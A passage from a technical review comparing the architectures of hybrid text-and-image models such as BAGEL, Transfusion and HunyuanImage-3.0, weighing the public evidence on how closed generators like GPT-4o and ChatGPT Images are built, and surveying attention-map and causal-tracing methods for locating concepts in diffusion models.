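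Transfusion matched the other model's FID with 2.9% of the compute, or about a thirty-fourth. Both models used the guidance strength from Chameleon, which was not the best setting for Transfusion.

The codebook may not explain the whole gap, because the Chameleon-style model also used purely causal attention within images, and the ablation shows how much that can hurt. The model also had several changes to keep training stable, which account for much of its weakness on text. At 0.76 billion parameters, these changes alone raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.0, and adding image tokens raised it to 11.8, while Transfusion reached 10.4. The comparison is therefore good evidence that Transfusion's overall recipe was better than Chameleon's as both stood in 2024, but weaker evidence that discrete tokens themselves make worse pictures. A longer run of Transfusion scored 0.63 on GenEval, just below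 Emu3's score with rewritten prompts.

*Transfusion* did not announce a release of its weights. Its recipe has been influential, but anyone who wants to examine a hybrid model's internals has to use a later model.

### BAGEL's two sets of weights

BAGEL is the most useful of these models for close study. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) released its code and checkpoints with *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*. BAGEL has 14 billion parameters, of which 7 billion are active for any one position, and 28 layers according to *The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026).

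The two numbers differ because BAGEL is a mixture of transformers. Deng and colleagues duplicated all the trainable weights of Qwen2.5, a trained language model. One copy, the understanding expert, processes text and the features that the semantic encoder SigLIP2 extracts from input images. The other, the generation expert, processes image latents. A fixed rule assigns each position to an expert based on the type of content it holds.

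The experts meet in the attention operation of every layer. If hᵢ is the hidden state at position i, and m is the expert in charge of that position, then

qᵢ = W_Q[m]·hᵢ, kᵢ = W_K[m]·hᵢ, vᵢ = W_V[m]·hᵢ

and attention then runs as usual over every position that the mask allows. An image position can therefore compute its query with the generation expert's weights and match it against a word's key from the understanding expert.

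Deng and colleagues tested this choice on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Copying all the weights gave lower losses than copying only the feed-forward layers (the part of each layer that handles positions separately) or copying nothing. The advantage was largest for image generation. All three versions needed the same compute, but the one with no copies had about half the parameters, so its smaller capacity may explain part of its higher loss. Deng and colleagues suggest that training for understanding and training for generation move the weights in different directions, but limit the claim to the scale they tested.

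Stable Diffusion 3 also has separate weights for text and image, but its text positions attend to the noisy image, so its word vectors change at every denoising step. In BAGEL, the prompt comes before the image and causal attention prevents it from attending to the image, so the word vectors stay the same for the whole run.

### Rectified flow

BAGEL makes its images by rectified flow, as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 do. The network's output v̂ is an estimate of the velocity ε − x, the direction of the straight line from the clean latent x to the noise ε. Sampling starts from noise at t = 1 and takes small steps towards t = 0:

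z₍ₜ₋Δ₎ = zₜ − Δ·v̂

If one number in the latent has the picture value x = 2 and the noise value ε = −1, then halfway between them z is 0.5 and the velocity, ε − x, is −3. A step of 0.1 toward the picture gives 0.5 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.8, which is the mixture of 60% picture and 40% noise.

One large step would be enough only if the network's velocity estimate were perfect. The network does not have x, so squared error trains it to predict the average velocity over all the pictures that fit the prompt and the noisy latent. At t = 1 that average covers every possible picture of the prompt, and following it in one step would produce a blur. Each smaller step rules out some of the possible pictures.

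Researchers can convert between this prediction and that of the original Stable Diffusion. The implied clean latent is zₜ − t·v̂, and the implied noise is zₜ + (1 − t)·v̂. In the example, these are 2 and −1. A method that needs a noise estimate or a preview of the finished picture can therefore get either from BAGEL.

### One prompt through BAGEL

Suppose a user asks BAGEL for "three oranges in a blue bowl" at 1024×1024. The autoencoder, which comes from FLUX.1 and stayed frozen in training, represents an image of that size as a 128×128 grid with 16 numbers per cell. BAGEL groups the cells into 2×2 patches, so the image takes 4,096 positions.

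| Stage | Input | Weights that run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the prompt | The words | Understanding expert, once |
| Planning (optional) | BAGEL's own text, one token at a time | Understanding expert, once per token |
| Denoising | 4,096 noisy patches, with the noise level added to each | Generation expert, at every step |
| Decoding | The finished latent | FLUX.1 decoder, once |
| Answering a follow-up question | The finished picture and the new words | SigLIP2 and the understanding expert for semantic features and words, generation expert for the clean latent |

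As BAGEL processes the prompt, each of its 28 layers produces keys and values for every word, and the program stores them. The understanding expert then does not run again until the image is finished. At every denoising step, the image positions in each layer attend to that layer's stored keys and values and to one another. BAGEL's developers randomly dropped the text 10% of the time in training to allow guidance.

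The generation expert receives information from "blue" only through stored keys and values, both those of "blue" itself and those of later tokens whose hidden states carry information from it. An experimenter can therefore replace these keys and values at one layer, or halfway through denoising, without changing how the model processes the prompt.

BAGEL can also write a plan before it generates an image. In one of its developers' examples, given a request for a car made of small cars, BAGEL first writes a much longer description. The image positions then attend to both this text and the user's words. Researchers studying how the prompt affects the image have to switch planning off or treat the plan as part of the prompt.

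After the last step, the clean latent replaces the noisy one in the stored context. *Transfusion* showed why noise in the context is a problem. When a caption followed an image in its training data, the model had to caption a noisy image. Limiting the noise in those cases raised the 0.76-billion-parameter model's captioning score from 25.4 to 29.4. BAGEL instead trains with two copies of each image, a noisy one for the denoising loss and a clean one for later positions to attend to.

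Like Janus, BAGEL must convert an image it has generated to pixels before it can extract the image's semantic features. Gong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Twins*, count this extra step as a drawback of hybrids with two kinds of image features. BAGEL can still use its generated images as context for later steps, which is why *Visual-Aware CoT* (2025) builds on it to let a model plan an image and then correct it.

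The semantic features also affect how BAGEL-type models edit images. In *G2TR*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) pruned some of these features using several existing rules. On BAGEL, the choice of rule made little difference to image understanding, with scores between 85.7 and 88.5 on one benchmark. In InternVL-U, another model with separate encoders, the same kinds of rule visibly damaged edits, even when the instruction was just to darken the background. There are few edit examples, but they suggest the "understanding" side also supplies visual detail for drawing.

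### Other ways of joining the parts

*Show-o* (2024) uses a single network of 1.3 billion parameters and keeps the codebook. It writes text token by token, but an image starts as a row of identical mask tokens after the prompt. At each step, the model predicts all the masked tokens at once, keeps its most confident predictions, and masks the rest again. It repeats this for a set number of steps, with guidance applied to the logits. The paper likens this to the denoising in Stable Diffusion because both make repeated passes over the whole image. However, *Show-o* has no continuous latent, and each position is either masked or filled, with no gradual removal of noise.

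Braun and colleagues put its successor, Show-o2, in a different class: models that generate images by diffusion or flow matching, with text and image in one shared transformer. A result from Show-o2 is therefore weak evidence about masked generation.

BLIP3-o joins the parts more loosely. A language model produces features, and a separate diffusion model uses them to make the image. Deng and colleagues call this design an external diffuser. They acknowledge that such models train quickly on little data and can score well, but object that the language model has to compress a long context into a few vectors. In BAGEL, by contrast, image positions can access every earlier token in every layer.

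The diffusion model in such a system may not work on a pixel latent. *BLIP3-o* (2025) compared generating CLIP features with generating an autoencoder's latents, and found that CLIP features with flow matching trained faster and gave better images. But CLIP features mostly reflect what a picture shows and preserve little of its exact appearance, so a further diffusion decoder has to generate the missing detail. Gong and colleagues list a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 14.7 decibels for pictures encoded and decoded with BLIP3-o's tokenizer, against 32.7 for the FLUX.1 autoencoder that BAGEL uses, which means the squared pixel error is roughly 60 times as large with BLIP3-o's tokenizer.

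*CHEERS* (2026) falls between BAGEL and BLIP3-o. At every denoising step, its 1.5-billion-parameter language model processes the noisy image together with the prompt, and a separate head of ten transformer blocks then predicts the velocity. BAGEL's understanding expert, by contrast, does not take part in the denoising.

These designs put the boundary between "language model" and "image generator" in different places. Patching hidden states in the language model can affect every denoising step in CHEERS, but in a model like BLIP3-o it can affect only the features handed over before denoising begins.

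### HunyuanImage-3.0

The largest open hybrid considered here is Tencent's HunyuanImage-3.0. The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) states that the model generates text by next-token prediction and images by diffusion on continuous latents, as Transfusion does. The report also describes a "native multimodal model" that unifies understanding and generation "within an autoregressive framework", which a reader could easily take to mean that it generates images token by token. Companies with closed systems use similar wording, which in this model's case would have misled anyone without access to the rest of the report.

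HunyuanImage-3.0 started from a language model with over 80 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active per token. It uses Transfusion's attention mask. Its autoencoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 16 and stores 32 numbers for each cell of the resulting grid. The model can set the image's size and aspect ratio by next-token prediction, using special text tokens, before denoising starts.

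Each layer has 64 feed-forward experts and a learned router that picks eight of them for each token. Unlike BAGEL, the model does not assign experts to text or images in advance. Tencent recorded which experts ran while the model generated images for 1,000 prompts, and found that text and image tokens used increasingly different experts in deeper layers. Training had partly separated the processing of text and images, even though both nominally share the same weights. The measurement does not show what the specialised experts do, or whether the images would be worse without the separation.

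*Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups HunyuanImage-3.0 with Infinity as a next-scale model and applies a method that reads cross-attention. Tencent's report describes no codebook, no sequence of scales and no cross-attention layers. Braun and colleagues, who also ran the model, agree with Tencent that it uses a shared transformer and diffusion. Tencent's account is the one to rely on, since its engineers built the model. Jiang and colleagues' numbers for HunyuanImage-3.0 are therefore hard to interpret as evidence about next-scale models or hybrids, at least until someone establishes what their code measured.

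HunyuanImage-3.0 is attractive as a stand-in because its pictures come close to those of closed systems. In Tencent's own test in September 2025, more than 100 professional evaluators compared outputs for 1,000 prompts, and the model came out ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Image by 5.0 percentage points and Google's Nano Banana by 2.6. Closed systems have changed since then. The model also went through several rounds of preference training and reinforcement learning, as a commercial generator might.

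Its size makes it awkward to study. Tencent describes a version pruned to 20 billion parameters that fits on one consumer graphics card, and a distilled one that needs only 4 to 8 network evaluations per picture. Results from either would need checking on the full model, because pruning and distillation can change a model's internals without changing its pictures much. The released weights are for the image generation module, which Tencent tuned only for drawing, so BAGEL is better for studying how the two abilities interact.

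### What hybrids should inherit from Stable Diffusion

The architecture of hybrid models suggests that some findings about Stable Diffusion will hold for them and others may not. Each of these predictions still needs to be tested on an actual hybrid.

Findings about the order of denoising should carry over best to closed models. At t = 0.9 the latent is one part picture to nine parts noise, and the network can recover only structure that spans many cells. Any network trained to denoise such latents should therefore settle the layout before the texture, wherever its prompt comes from. CHEERS behaves this way. A gate in its head controls how much fine detail to add, and it opens further as the noise falls, though no loss term requires this. This is modest evidence, because the developers designed the head to handle meaning first and detail second.

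A better test would replace the stored keys and values of BAGEL's prompt partway through a run. Changing "three oranges" to "five lemons" at a high noise level should change both the number and the colour. At a lower level, the colour might still change while the number stays at three. If the number could change as late as the colour, the expectation that the number is settled first would be wrong.

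Such comparisons should go by noise level rather than step number, because the first ten of fifty steps can cover quite different noise levels in two models. Many flow models shift their schedule with the formula t̃ = αt / (1 + (α − 1)t), which *CHEERS* also gives. BAGEL used a shift of α = 4 for high-resolution training, which moves t = 0.5 to 0.8. A sampler with the same shift would still have a latent that is 80% noise halfway through its steps.

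Findings about the continuous latent should carry over where the hybrid has a similar one, including methods that fix or edit the starting noise and perhaps traces that a decoder leaves in the pixels. BAGEL and FLUX.1 share an autoencoder, so a trace found in both would most likely come from the decoder. Show-o has no such latent. BLIP3-o diffuses CLIP features, which probably behave differently. Gong and colleagues found that features from SigLIP, a similar encoder, vary smoothly across the picture and vary much less once the category is fixed, while an autoencoder's latents keep fine detail that the category does not determine. Once the prompt is given, the output of a diffusion model that works on semantic features may therefore vary much less.

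There is little reason to expect findings about how Stable Diffusion uses the prompt to carry over to hybrids. The original Stable Diffusion uses one fixed set of text vectors, while a hybrid such as BAGEL uses keys and values from every layer of a language model. Some methods remove a concept from Stable Diffusion by editing its cross-attention weights. The nearest equivalents in BAGEL are the key and value weights of the understanding expert, which the model also needs for reading and writing text. In HunyuanImage-3.0, text and image positions share the same attention weights. An edit that is harmless in Stable Diffusion could therefore damage either model's ability to read and write text.

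Results about layer depth differ widely between hybrids. Braun and colleagues took a word's hidden state from an ordinary sentence and inserted it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". The insertion worked if the model drew the inserted word. The latest layer at which it worked best was layer 8 of 28 in BAGEL, 9 of 32 in HunyuanImage-3.0 and 27 of 28 in Show-o2. The study tested only twelve common nouns and a limited set of layers, but the difference is too large to assume that a layer number found in one hybrid applies to another, let alone to a closed system.

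BAGEL's training data includes some images from existing text-to-image models, for which the paper cites Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. FLUX.1 also generated the target images for part of the data that teaches planning. If BAGEL's images share a pattern with those models' images, BAGEL may have learned it from them. This is less of a problem for evidence from hidden states or interventions than for a resemblance between finished images.

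All of this assumes a hybrid in which the full prompt stays available during denoising. Some researchers suspect that GPT-4o has a diffusion decoder, which could be as loosely connected to the language model as BLIP3-o's. In that case, the language model might determine the objects, their number and their rough arrangement before denoising begins, and the early steps that fix the layout in Stable Diffusion would have little left to determine.

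## What is known about how closed image generators are built

OpenAI calls GPT-4o's image generator autoregressive, while some outside researchers think it contains a diffusion model. Both could be right, because a transformer can generate a compact code for a picture and a diffusion model can then turn that code into pixels. Many confident descriptions of closed systems are guesses. The best evidence about a closed design is a statement from the company that built it, although such statements are short and the company chooses what to disclose. Inferences from finished pictures are weaker, especially when other designs could have produced the same pictures.

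### What OpenAI said about GPT-4o

The main statement about how a closed image generator is built is one sentence in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (25 March 2025). OpenAI describes GPT-4o's image generator as "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT", unlike DALL·E, "which operates as a diffusion model". The introduction adds that the generator is embedded deep in GPT-4o's architecture and can use all of the model's knowledge.

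That rules out a design like Stable Diffusion's, where a diffusion model does all the generation, but it leaves most of the design open. OpenAI's addendum is about safety and does not mention a tokenizer, a decoder or the model's size. It also does not explain whether the model predicts codebook entries or continuous vectors, or in what order, though press reports at the launch said it generated images from left to right and top to bottom.

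The word "autoregressive" does not settle these questions either, since Tencent applied it even to HunyuanImage-3.0, which generates images by diffusion. OpenAI's explicit contrast with DALL·E makes such a loose use less likely, but a model that generates tokens one after another and then passes them to a diffusion decoder would still fit OpenAI's sentence.

"Natively embedded" also doesn't establish that the same weights answer a user's questions and generate images. In describing its filters, OpenAI refers to a "primary chat model" that can refuse to start image generation, and to a "4o image generation tool" that the system calls. These could be the same network, or the tool could be a separate copy of GPT-4o with further training on images, much as Emu3-Gen is a separate copy of Emu3.

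### The whiteboard in the launch post

A sample picture in OpenAI's launch post contains a more specific hint. It shows a woman writing on a glass whiteboard, and OpenAI's staff specified the text in the prompt. The text describes a hypothetical system in which one big autoregressive transformer directly models p(text, pixels, sound), the joint probability of all three kinds of data. It then lists advantages, such as better lettering and pictures that draw on world knowledge, followed by two drawbacks.

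One drawback is "varying bit-rate across modalities". A 1024×1024 colour picture contains over three million numbers, while the sentence describing it may take twenty tokens, so a model that predicted raw pixels would use nearly all its compute on the picture. The other drawback is that compute is "not adaptive", which presumably means that a patch of blank sky takes as much compute as a face. The proposed fixes include modelling compressed representations instead of pixels. In *GPT-ImgEval*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025) point to a small diagram in the same picture that shows tokens passing through a transformer and then through diffusion to become pixels.

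The diagram is the best public evidence that GPT-4o's generator had a diffusion stage. Employees of the company that built the system wrote the prompt, and the diagram is oddly specific for something invented for a demonstration. But the text starts with "Suppose" and reads as an argument for a kind of design rather than a specification of the finished product.

### OpenAI's later generators

OpenAI has since replaced that generator with GPT-Image-1.5 in December 2025, ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, Images 2.5 in September and Images 2.6 in November. It has also become less willing to discuss design. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, OpenAI called Images 2.0 a "generalist model" or "GPT for images" and declined to say whether it was a diffusion model, an autoregressive model or a hybrid.

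Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* quotes OpenAI's research lead Boyuan Chen as saying that the architecture was "revamped from scratch", so facts about the 2025 generator may not hold for the 2026 one. The new model could still be autoregressive, as the phrase "GPT for images" suggests, but Chen would not confirm this.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 covers safety and discloses nothing about the architecture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) adds a paragraph on training data, which came from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers. It names two models, Sunburst and Flare, but does not explain how either works.

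These documents do describe some of the software around the generator. Images 2.0 has a thinking mode, which can search the web and reason about a request before making a picture. OpenAI tested the system with and without thinking, using prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. Before filtering, 22.0% of the pictures made without thinking broke the rules, compared with 6.7% of those made with it. OpenAI explains that it trained the thinking model to turn such requests into safe ones. The generator was therefore often working from a different request from the tester's, and an outsider who sees only the prompt and the picture can't tell which part of the system made the difference.

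Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) describes two settings that developers can adjust: "complexity", which determines how much the model plans a scene before generating it, and "quality", which governs detail. Anyone testing the generator through the API should keep both fixed. The planning stage does not indicate how the model makes the pixels, since BAGEL also plans in words and then draws by rectified flow. Speed is of little help either. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that Flare can finish a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds, but any of the designs could do that with enough hardware or distillation.

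OpenAI's safety tests of Images 2.5 give another small clue. To measure what the models know about biology and computer security, OpenAI took tests written for language models, had the image models draw their working and final answer in a picture, and graded the drawn answer. This only makes sense if the generator has access to a language model's knowledge. That knowledge could be in the network that draws, or a separate language model could work out the answer and pass it on. OpenAI reports only that neither model reached its "High" risk threshold for biology or cybersecurity.

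OpenAI charges for pictures by the token, but the number of tokens billed cannot establish that the model writes a grid of codebook entries. The programmer Simon Willison asked gpt-image-2, the API version of Images 2.0, for a 3840×2160 picture and was charged for 13,342 output tokens. If each token stood for a cell of 16×16 pixels, as in LlamaGen, that picture would need 32,400 tokens. With cells of 32×32 pixels, it would need about 8,100. Neither matches the number billed, which may include tokens used for planning, or a "token" may just be a unit of price.

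### Google and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page describes the company's image models as "built on Gemini". The latest, Nano Banana 2.1, runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to Finance.ua's *Google выпустила новую модель генерации изображений Nano Banana 2.1*. "Built on Gemini" identifies what the models were developed from, but any kind of unified model in this report could fit that description. BAGEL and Janus, for example, both started from language models but generate images in quite different ways.

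Google stated in its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models that they could output images as discrete tokens. A discrete-token design is therefore a reasonable first guess for their successors, but Google has released several generations of Gemini since then and could have changed how the models generate images without changing the name.

Clubic's *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1* reports that Google corrected a fault that made patterns repeat in panoramic pictures, which can be up to eight times as wide as they are high. The fault doesn't help to show whether the generator is a token model or a diffusion model, because both kinds can produce it. Zhou and colleagues found that open token models tend to repeat themselves, which could explain the fault, but Stable Diffusion also tends to duplicate objects in pictures much larger than those it trained on.

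xAI made the most explicit statement of the three companies. When it added the image generator Aurora to Grok in December 2024, it described Aurora as an autoregressive mixture-of-experts network that learned to predict the next token in mixed text and image data. On its face, this describes something like Chameleon or Emu3, with experts added. It still leaves out the tokenizer and the decoder, and it applies to Aurora as xAI released it, not automatically to whatever now generates images in Grok.

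Guesses about how all these systems are built can easily be mistaken for facts. BestHub's *OpenAI Images 2.0 Deep Dive* includes a product comparison that labels gpt-image-2 an "autoregressive transformer" and Nano Banana 2 a "mixed architecture", alongside ordinary information about features and cost. OpenAI had refused to disclose gpt-image-2's architecture. Labels like these should not be treated as evidence without a source.

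### The GPT-ImgEval test

*GPT-ImgEval* makes the most direct attempt to infer a closed generator's design from its pictures, though most of the paper measures how well GPT-4o draws and edits. The work dates from the first days after GPT-4o's image generator appeared. The generator had no API at the beginning of April 2025, so Yan and colleagues wrote scripts that typed prompts into the ChatGPT website, using a new window for each one, and saved the results.

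Yan and colleagues concentrated on two possible designs. One was a next-scale model like VAR, which they considered because the animation on the ChatGPT website showed a blurry picture gradually becoming sharp. The other was an autoregressive transformer whose output goes to a diffusion model, which produces the picture.

To test whether GPT-4o decodes its images with a next-scale or a diffusion-based method, the team generated 10,000 images with a next-scale generator and 10,000 with a diffusion-based one, using the same GenEval prompts. They trained a binary classifier to tell the two sets apart, then ran it on images from GPT-4o. The classifier "consistently" labeled those images as diffusion. The team considered this strong empirical evidence and concluded that GPT-4o probably decodes its images with a diffusion head.

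They also cited the whiteboard and the pictures GPT-4o makes. The pictures have the varied textures and natural scenes that they associate with diffusion, while their close fit to the prompt suggests an autoregressive stage. They think a weakly conditioned diffusion model would explain why colours and textures often shift across the whole picture when a user edits one small region.

Yan and colleagues then proposed four complete candidate designs. All four have a diffusion head but use different encoders to turn pictures into input for the transformer. The team favours continuous vectors over codebook entries, partly because GPT-4o could not return a picture unchanged even when told to do nothing, whereas they regard codebook tokenizers as good at reconstruction. They also cite earlier work which found that rounding to a codebook harms a model's understanding of images.

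### How much the classifier can show

A classifier with two classes has to pick one of them. Suppose it has learned its task perfectly and saw equal numbers of both kinds. For a picture x, its output is then

P(diffusion | x) = p_D(x) / (p_D(x) + p_V(x))

where p_D(x) is how likely the diffusion generator was to produce x, and p_V(x) is the same for the next-scale generator. Only the ratio matters. If x is a thousand times likelier under the diffusion generator, the classifier is 99.9% confident, even if x looks almost nothing like the pictures from either one. GPT-4o's pictures came from neither training set, so high confidence would not mean a close match.

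Getting the same result on many pictures doesn't fix this, because every picture from GPT-4o passes through the same final steps. If one of those steps leaves a trace that the classifier associates with diffusion, the classifier will make the same judgment about all of them because of that trace.

The choice of classes is a more serious problem. Neither set came from a model that generates codebook tokens in reading order, as LlamaGen, Emu3 and Janus do, even though such a model is the most straightforward reading of OpenAI's own description. The classifier therefore could not choose this type of model, and evidence against next-scale prediction is not evidence against it.

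The classifier may also have learned to recognise something other than the method of generation. The last network to process a picture is usually a decoder, and different decoders leave different traces regardless of the earlier steps. With only one generator per class, the classifier could have relied on any difference between the two systems, not just the difference between diffusion and next-scale prediction. *GPT-ImgEval* names neither generator, and its text does not report the classifier's accuracy on held-out pictures or on generators it had not seen.

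Upscaling could produce the same result. Yan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o has a built-in step that enlarges and sharpens its pictures, because it returned a sharp image when they gave it a blurry one and asked for no changes. They also cite 99% accuracy for NPR, a detector designed to find traces of upsampling, but their table gives NPR 78.25%, and the figure near 99% belongs to another detector, FakeVLM. The evidence for an upscaler is therefore weaker than their text suggests. If there is one, the classifier may have detected its traces. If the upscaler is also a diffusion model, the answer "diffusion" would be correct for the upscaler but would not show how the original picture was generated.

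As an invented example, suppose the classifier has a 95% chance of outputting "diffusion" if GPT-4o has a diffusion decoder, and a 60% chance if it does not, because of upscaling and the missing class. A "diffusion" output would then multiply the odds that GPT-4o has a diffusion decoder by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. This would raise a 50% probability to about 61%, which makes the output useful but far from strong evidence.

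The argument for continuous vectors is even weaker. Codebook tokenizers are not especially faithful, and in Sun and colleagues' comparison, LlamaGen's reproduced pixels less accurately than Stable Diffusion's continuous autoencoder did. But unrequested changes to a picture suggest that the system stores what the picture shows and loses its exact appearance, which can happen with or without a codebook. For example, BLIP3-o's continuous features lose far more of the original pixels than FLUX.1's autoencoder does. Janus avoids the problem with understanding by using separate encoders for understanding and generation, and OpenAI could have done the same.

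Yan and colleagues note that the brush tool regenerates the entire picture even when the user marks a small area. Any generator that redraws everything can alter parts that should have stayed the same, so the shifting colours after a small edit do not point to diffusion in particular. The website's animation is equally poor evidence for next-scale prediction, since a web page can blur a preview however the model made the image.

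Researchers could run a better version of the test with open models. They would use several generators for each design, including models that produce tokens in reading order, run all the pictures through the same upscaler, and save them in the same file format. They would leave some generators out of the classifier's training data entirely, then check whether it could identify those generators' designs. If it failed on BLIP3-o or Emu3, whose designs are public, there would be no reason to trust it on GPT-4o. The classifier would also need a "none of these" category.

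Watermarks now make such a test harder. OpenAI adds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to pictures from Images 2.5, and Clubic reports that Google's own pictures carry it too. A classifier could easily respond to the watermark rather than to traces of the architecture, and so show a resemblance between OpenAI's and Google's generators that comes only from the watermark.

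### Which open designs remain candidates

The best-supported design for the GPT-4o generator of March 2025 is an autoregressive transformer followed by some kind of diffusion decoder. This design is consistent with the addendum, the whiteboard and the classifier, though most of the support comes from the whiteboard. It seems more likely than not to be correct.

Even that covers two different arrangements, and Yan and colleagues switch between them. In one, the transformer finishes its tokens and a diffusion model then produces the whole picture from them. BLIP3-o is the closest open model to this discussed so far. In the other, which they compare to the model MAR, a diffusion process generates the continuous vector for each token in turn. They list the open model Orthus as having a diffusion head of roughly this type. The first arrangement can revise the entire picture while it denoises,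 but the second fixes its tokens as it goes, much as LlamaGen does.

| Closed generator | What its maker has disclosed | Open designs that remain candidates | How firmly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o image generation (March 2025) | Autoregressive, embedded in ChatGPT, with a hint of a diffusion stage | Transformer with a diffusion decoder or head (BLIP3-o, Orthus), then reading-order tokens (Emu3, Janus), then next-scale prediction | A moderate preference for a diffusion stage |
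| ChatGPT Images 2.0 to 2.6 (2026) | For 2.0, "GPT for images" and an architecture "revamped from scratch" | All of the above, and hybrids such as BAGEL | No firm preference |
| Gemini image models (Nano Banana) | Built on Gemini, whose first version could output discrete tokens | Reading-order tokens, next-scale prediction and every kind of hybrid | A weak preference for tokens, from a 2023 statement |
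| Aurora (December 2024) | Autoregressive next-token prediction on mixed text and images | Discrete-token models such as Chameleon and Emu3, or continuous tokens with a diffusion head | Fairly firm on next-token prediction, open on the decoder |

The 2025 generator seems unlikely to be built like BAGEL or Transfusion, because a company with such a system would have had little reason to contrast it with DALL·E by calling DALL·E the diffusion model. However, given Tencent's wording, this design can't be ruled out entirely.

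How much this uncertainty matters depends on the research question. Emu3 and Janus are reasonable stand-ins for studying how the 2025 generator's transformer uses the prompt while generating image tokens, whether or not that generator ends with a diffusion decoder. Traces in the pixels depend almost entirely on the decoder, so findings about them from Emu3 could be worthless. There is little reason to expect a finding to hold for the 2026 generators unless it appears in both token models and hybrids.

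## Attention maps and the location of concepts

A finding about an open generator is safer to extend to a closed one if it has already held in a generator with a different design. Researchers have checked whether two early results on Stable Diffusion also hold in newer diffusion models and in Infinity, the next-scale model. The first is that attention maps show which part of a picture each word influenced. The second is that a model's knowledge of a particular thing, such as an artist's style, is stored in particular layers.

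### Maps from words to regions

Each cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion runs several attention operations side by side. These are called heads, and each has its own learned weights and produces its own attention map at every denoising step. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 128 such heads, so a picture made in 50 steps comes with 6,400 maps. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined them into a single heat map for each word w:

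D_w = (1/H) Σₕ Fₕ( (1/T) Σₜ Mₜ,ₕ,w )

Here Mₜ,ₕ,w is the column for word w in head h's map at step t, T is the number of steps, and H is the number of heads. Heads work at different resolutions, so Fₕ enlarges each result to the picture's size before the final average.

Tang and colleagues tested DAAM's maps for nouns by using them to outline objects, and asked people to rate the maps for all kinds of words. They then used DAAM to study faults in the pictures. Prompts that named two things of the same kind, such as two animals, gave worse pictures, and adjectives influenced too much of the image.

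The maps locate objects fairly well. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, generated 100 pictures of ten kinds of animal with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They compared DAAM's map for the animal's name with an outline from a separate segmentation model, dividing the area the two shapes share by the total area they cover. DAAM scored 0.75 at the best of three brightness cut-offs.

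The choice of heads matters, though. At the same cut-off, averaging only the 30 heads most associated with animals gave 0.78, and averaging the 30 least associated gave 0.62. That gap is more convincing than the small gain over DAAM, which is unreliable because Park and colleagues chose the number 30 using the same 100 pictures, and both 20 and 40 heads scored below DAAM.

In one example, a prompt about a mouse and other office objects produced both an animal and a computer mouse. The attention heads associated with animals highlighted the animal, and those associated with electronics highlighted the computer mouse, while DAAM's average covered both. Averaging over all heads can therefore hide that one word had two separate effects.

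Even a good map only records attention weights, which is weaker evidence than showing what the image depended on. CLIP's text encoder also lets each word's vector include information from earlier words, so in "red cube", attention to "cube" can also carry information about "red".

### Causal tracing

To find out what a picture depends on, a researcher has to change something inside the model. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, did this with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that comes from research on language models. It uses three runs:

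1. In the clean run, the model receives the caption as usual, and the researcher saves each layer's output.
2. In the corrupted run, noise in the caption's vectors spoils the picture.
3. In the restored run, the caption is still corrupted, but the researcher puts back one layer's output from the clean run.

If the restored picture matches the original caption again, that layer's output carried enough information to repair the picture. Basu and colleagues measured the match with a CLIP score and traced objects, styles, colours and actions separately.

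In the U-Net, the layers that could repair a picture were spread throughout the network and differed between attributes. For example, the self-attention in the first layer mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. But in the text encoder, only the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject could repair the picture.

*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu et al., 2024) reports that causal tracing failed to pinpoint knowledge in two later models, SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, so it did not reveal a single state that would be convenient to edit. Both are diffusion models, but SDXL combines two text encoders and DeepFloyd IF uses the language model T5. The single state was therefore probably a property of one CLIP encoder working alone, and is little evidence about diffusion models in general.

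Basu and colleagues then introduced a different method, LocoGen, which intervenes on the U-Net's cross-attention layers and measures the direct effect on the picture. With it, they found that a small fraction of the U-Net's layers controlled each visual attribute.

This result may be compatible with the earlier finding that knowledge is spread across the U-Net, because the two methods measure different things. Causal tracing tests whether one intact layer can restore the image when the rest of the run is damaged, whereas LocoGen tests how an intact run changes when a few layers receive different information about the prompt. Several layers might each be able to restore the image, even if only a few of them normally introduce the style.

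### Location in diffusion transformers

Later diffusion models replaced the U-Net with a transformer, so a layer number from Stable Diffusion has no obvious equivalent in them. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) looks for places where knowledge is concentrated in three such models: PixArt-α and SANA, which keep cross-attention, and FLUX.1, which uses joint attention.

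They scored how much each word j contributes to each image position i in a given block of the transformer:

cᵢⱼ = ‖ Σₕ aᵢⱼ⁽ʰ⁾ · vⱼ⁽ʰ⁾ · W_O⁽ʰ⁾ ‖

Here a is the attention weight in head h, v is the word's value vector, and W_O is the matrix that maps the head's output back to the position's hidden state. The score is the length of the vector that the word adds to that state. A word that gets a lot of attention but has a small value vector scores low, whereas DAAM would count its attention in full.

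Averaging this score over positions, prompts and random seeds gives one number per block for a concept such as Batman. Zarei and colleagues then tested the highest-scoring blocks by swapping their prompt to "a character walking through a desert", while all the others received "the Batman walking through a desert". If Batman disappeared from the picture, the model needed those blocks to draw him.

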